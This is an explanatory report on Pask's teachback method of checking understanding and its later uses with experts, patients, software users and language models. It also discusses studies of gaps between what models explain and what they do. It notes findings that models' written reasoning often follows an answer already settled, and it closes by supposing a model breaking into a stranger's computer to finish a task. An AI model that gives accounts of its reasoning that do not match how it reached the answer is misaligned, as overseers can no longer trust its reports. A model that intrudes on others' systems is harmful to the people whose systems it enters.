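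Pask's results make it hard to judge how well teachback checks understanding, because students repeat a teachback until they succeed, so almost nobody ends up failing. Judging a test requires knowing how many people pass without understanding and how many fail despite understanding, and Pask's results include neither number. The record of mistaken explanations could in principle have shown whether students who made mistakes at first did worse later, but there were 11 students and nearly all their written scores were close to 96.5 per cent, which left little difference to predict. Pask also doesn't report checking whether two tutors would judge the same taped teachback the same way.

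*Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* suggests that explaining prompts students to check whether they have understood everything, which may make their judgements of their own understanding more accurate. That could help students decide what to revise, but it doesn't show how accurately tutors can judge students' understanding from teachback. To test this, researchers could teach all the students in the same way and have two tutors independently judge each student's first explanation and derivation, without correcting anything. The students would then take a multiple-choice test and, later, solve problems they had not seen before. If the tutors agreed with each other and their judgements predicted performance on those problems better than the multiple-choice scores did, that would justify using teachback as a test as well as a way of teaching.

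## Using teachback with experts, patients and AI systems

In Pask's experiments, the learner explained and a tutor or a machine judged. Others have since given these roles to different people, and several versions leave out the derivation.

| Use | Who explains | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pask's teachback | The learner | A tutor or a machine |
| Interviews with experts | The interviewer, after hearing the expert | The expert |
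| Studies of software users | The user | Trained raters, afterwards |
| Medical teach-back | The patient | A doctor or nurse |
| Tests of language models | The model | Researchers, or the model itself |

### Experts, software users and patients

In the 1980s, companies wanted to build expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as diagnosing a fault. They first had to find out those rules, a task known as knowledge elicitation. Johnson and Johnson (1987) proposed a method in *Knowledge elicitation involving teachback interviewing*, a chapter in Alison Kidd's handbook *Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*. The expert describes how they do something, and the interviewer explains it back, correcting the account until the expert accepts it. The interviewer is in the learner's position but has no map of the subject, since the interview is meant to produce one.

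Suppose a maintenance engineer says that she replaces the bearings when a pump makes a grinding noise. The interviewer explains back that grinding means worn bearings. She objects that a pump starved of liquid can sound much the same, so she always checks the inlet first. She hadn't thought to mention the check, and a program based on her first description would have led people to replace good bearings. The interviewer can then ask why the two faults sound alike and explain her answer back, which comes close to Pask's derivation.

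The expert can tell whether the interviewer has understood, but nobody checks the expert. Experts may leave out steps they no longer notice taking, or accept the interviewer's oversimplified account out of politeness. The interviewer can guard against this by using the account to predict what the expert will do in a new case, then watching whether the expert does it.

In studies of software users, the participants do the explaining. Gerrit van der Veer extended Pask's method in 1990 to compare users' mental models, the pictures people form of how a system works. *The Object Relational impedance mismatch from a cognitive point of view* (Benvenuti and van der Veer, 2014) describes the procedure. Participants explain the system on paper to an imaginary colleague or student with similar experience. Some questions are about what things are and others about what happens when somebody uses the system,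 and participants may answer in text, drawings, keywords or diagrams. At least two trained raters, who don't know who wrote the answers, then independently sort them into categories fixed in advance.

Benvenuti and van der Veer showed 101 computing students a list from an online bookshop and asked how many different "Book-objects" it contained. The list had six complete rows, but two of the books appeared twice. Forty-seven students counted four objects and 26 counted six. Both answers are defensible, because programmers use "object" both for a book and for each stored copy of its details. Most third-year students of information engineering counted six, while most of those in software engineering counted four. The researchers wanted to find this disagreement, whereas a tutor working from a single expert's map would have marked one of the two answers wrong.

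One weakness of the method is that raters need considerable training to work out what each participant meant. The other 28 students gave answers that fitted neither count, and an imaginary colleague cannot ask anyone to clarify a vague answer. Benvenuti and van der Veer also do not report how often their three raters agreed. Still, their method has independent raters judge uncorrected explanations, which Pask's own experiments did not.

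Doctors and nurses use teach-back to check that patients understand what they need to do. A patient might say when to take a medicine and which side effects to report, and the nurse explains again if anything is wrong or missing. The nurse does not ask for a derivation, so a patient can pass without knowing why the medicine works or why the timing matters. This may be enough for safe use at home. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 20 studies, found benefits across a wide range of settings and outcomes. The usual accounts of the medical method do not trace it to Pask, and any influence from his work seems to be undocumented.

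### Pask's view of machine understanding

Pask was willing to count a machine as a participant in a conversation. Tilak and colleagues explain that he distinguished the physical body or device, which he called an M-individual, from the participant it runs, a P-individual, roughly as one distinguishes hardware from software. In *Aspects of Machine Intelligence*, an essay in Nicholas Negroponte's book *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975), he treated intelligence as something an outside observer attributes to a conversation when the participants' dialogue shows understanding. On this view, a machine has to be able to explain and derive topics with the other participants, whatever it is made of.

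In a 1972 passage that Tilak and colleagues quote, Pask argued that a system can only be said to teach if it can also learn from its student, who may swap roles with it. A chatbot today can use a correction for the rest of a conversation. But the conversation does not normally change the underlying model, so the correction is lost afterwards unless the system stores it.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues instead that we need evidence from inside a model before we credit it with understanding. Part of this evidence would be circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a procedure rather than recall memorised facts. Such a circuit resembles a concept in Pask's sense. Pask had to infer concepts from what people said and did, but researchers can now observe some of what happens inside a language model.

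### What language models can explain and what they can do

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge amounts of text. Researchers have compared these models' explanations with their other abilities, but they were not testing Pask's procedure, so the comparisons with teachback below are this report's own.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, though, they still got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, where guessing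 would get half wrong, and failed 40 per cent of both the production and editing tasks. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly. If models can go wrong in ways that people do not, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that a model understands.

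Pask would not have accepted anyone's definition as proof of understanding. The models could have copied their definitions from their training text, which his rule against copying forbids, and nobody asked them to derive one concept from others. The results suggest that an examiner who asked only for definitions would have overestimated the models' understanding. Asking for a working example as well, as in teachback, would have caught many of the failures.

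*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the good objections that students also memorise definitions they cannot use and that the study had no human comparison group. Pask's improvident students, who recited a formula shared by two kinds of oscillator but did not use it, support the first point. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that many failures held against models have close counterparts in people, whose logical reasoning depends heavily on what a problem is about. The post also complains that the study's numbers are inflated, but this is only partly right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates so that guessing would score 1, and the post halves every rate to undo this. They had not doubled the production and editing rates, however, so the 40 per cent figures stand.

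The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Results for newer models are mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at recognising answers to algorithmic problems. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing them, but Opus only 0.08 lower. Both models still had a large gap between the two tasks on computer code.

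A method that involves little understanding can also produce a good result. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the sentences of a passage had to form a palindrome, with the second half mirroring the first. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the structure but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs of sentences. An older model, Llama 405B, copied its first three sentences in reverse order and got full marks. Pask would have accepted the copied passage as a working model because it does what the task requires, and would then have asked Llama to explain why it worked.

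Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, came closer to a teachback by asking for both an explanation and a result. They used 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver had to state the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. When the puzzles were given as numbers, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 77 per cent of them, while people who saw pictures did so for 73 per cent. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

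In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colours, put their code numbers in order and took the second smallest, which gave the right answer by luck. A second puzzle with different colours could reveal the shortcut, just as a second capacitor reveals that a learner has matched elasticity to capacitance. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, by contrast, the models got few grids right, but a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones, so marking only the grids would have underestimated them.

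Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind and tested each rule on ten grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A solver who has found the rule and can apply it reliably should get all ten. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models might do better. They also found that, inside the models, puzzles clustered more by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, than by broader ideas such as inside and outside. This is some evidence of general procedures, though not always the ones the puzzles were meant to test.

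### When a model marks its own work

Marking explanations takes people a long time, so researchers sometimes have models do it. For *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) took 20 concepts from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. A model explained each concept, wrote questions based on its explanation and reworded each question three times. It then answered all the versions without seeing the explanation. The models did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro itself.

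Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models explain better than they understand, but they acknowledge that a low score could also mean that the explanation was wrong or that the model wrote a bad question. Scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.36, so one accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the other, which is too little to justify replacing an outside test.

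They also measured whether rewording a question changed the answer:

consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / (number of versions)

With four versions, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that gives two different answers scores 0.75. Average scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are a little less impressive than they look, because a model that gives four different answers still scores 0.25, and a model can score 1 by giving the same wrong answer every time.

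Mancoridis and colleagues also had models mark their own answers, and in one example a Claude model rejected a correct answer it had given earlier. The model had written a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and had answered that they were third cousins. This was right, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

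A model that gives consistent answers may be no more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something to meet a given condition, such as an example of a concept, and then judged whether its output met that condition. The more consistent models also repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed more often, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam.

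This pattern held across models, but a given model was no more likely to make mistakes on the concepts where it was most consistent. The comparison covered only ten models, so some other difference between them could be responsible. Mancoridis and Hitzig also warn that some models may tend to say yes, which would make them look consistent. An AI teachback therefore needs a check from outside the model, such as an expert or a program that runs the explanation.

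### Copied explanations and stated reasons

A language model's training data is the equivalent of Pask's record of demonstrations. It contains many explanations of most school subjects, and companies rarely publish it in full. A model's fluent account of the circle may closely paraphrase something in that data, and an examiner would have no practical way to find out.

A partial solution is for the examiner to invent a topic, as Pask's group did with their imaginary animals. Suppose two people in a fictional society are "tarns" if their grandfathers were brothers. A model should be able to derive from this that tarns share a pair of great-grandparents. The examiner could then ask whether everyone who shares a pair of great-grandparents is a tarn. The answer is no, because the related grandparents might have been sisters. A model that has treated "tarn" as another word for "second cousin" is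 likely to get this wrong. None of the studies above required a derivation in Pask's full sense, so they do not show how well current models would do.

It is also unclear how well a model's explanation describes what it did. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, typically settled on an answer about a quarter of the way through that reasoning. Much of what they wrote after that cannot be how they found the answer.

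*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people, like models, cannot observe their own internal workings. On this view, an explanation is correct if it fits the subject, whether or not it records how the speaker reached the answer. Pask judged explanations similarly, by running them. But he also took a successful explanation as evidence of a procedure inside the learner, and that inference is weaker if the explanation came after the answer. Beger and colleagues found that models' grids matched the rules the models stated in over 90 per cent of the cases checked. This is reassuring, although a model could have found the answer first and then made up a rule to fit it.

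A model may understand a topic but not act on that understanding. For example, it might correctly explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is harmful, yet still break into one when that would help it finish a task.
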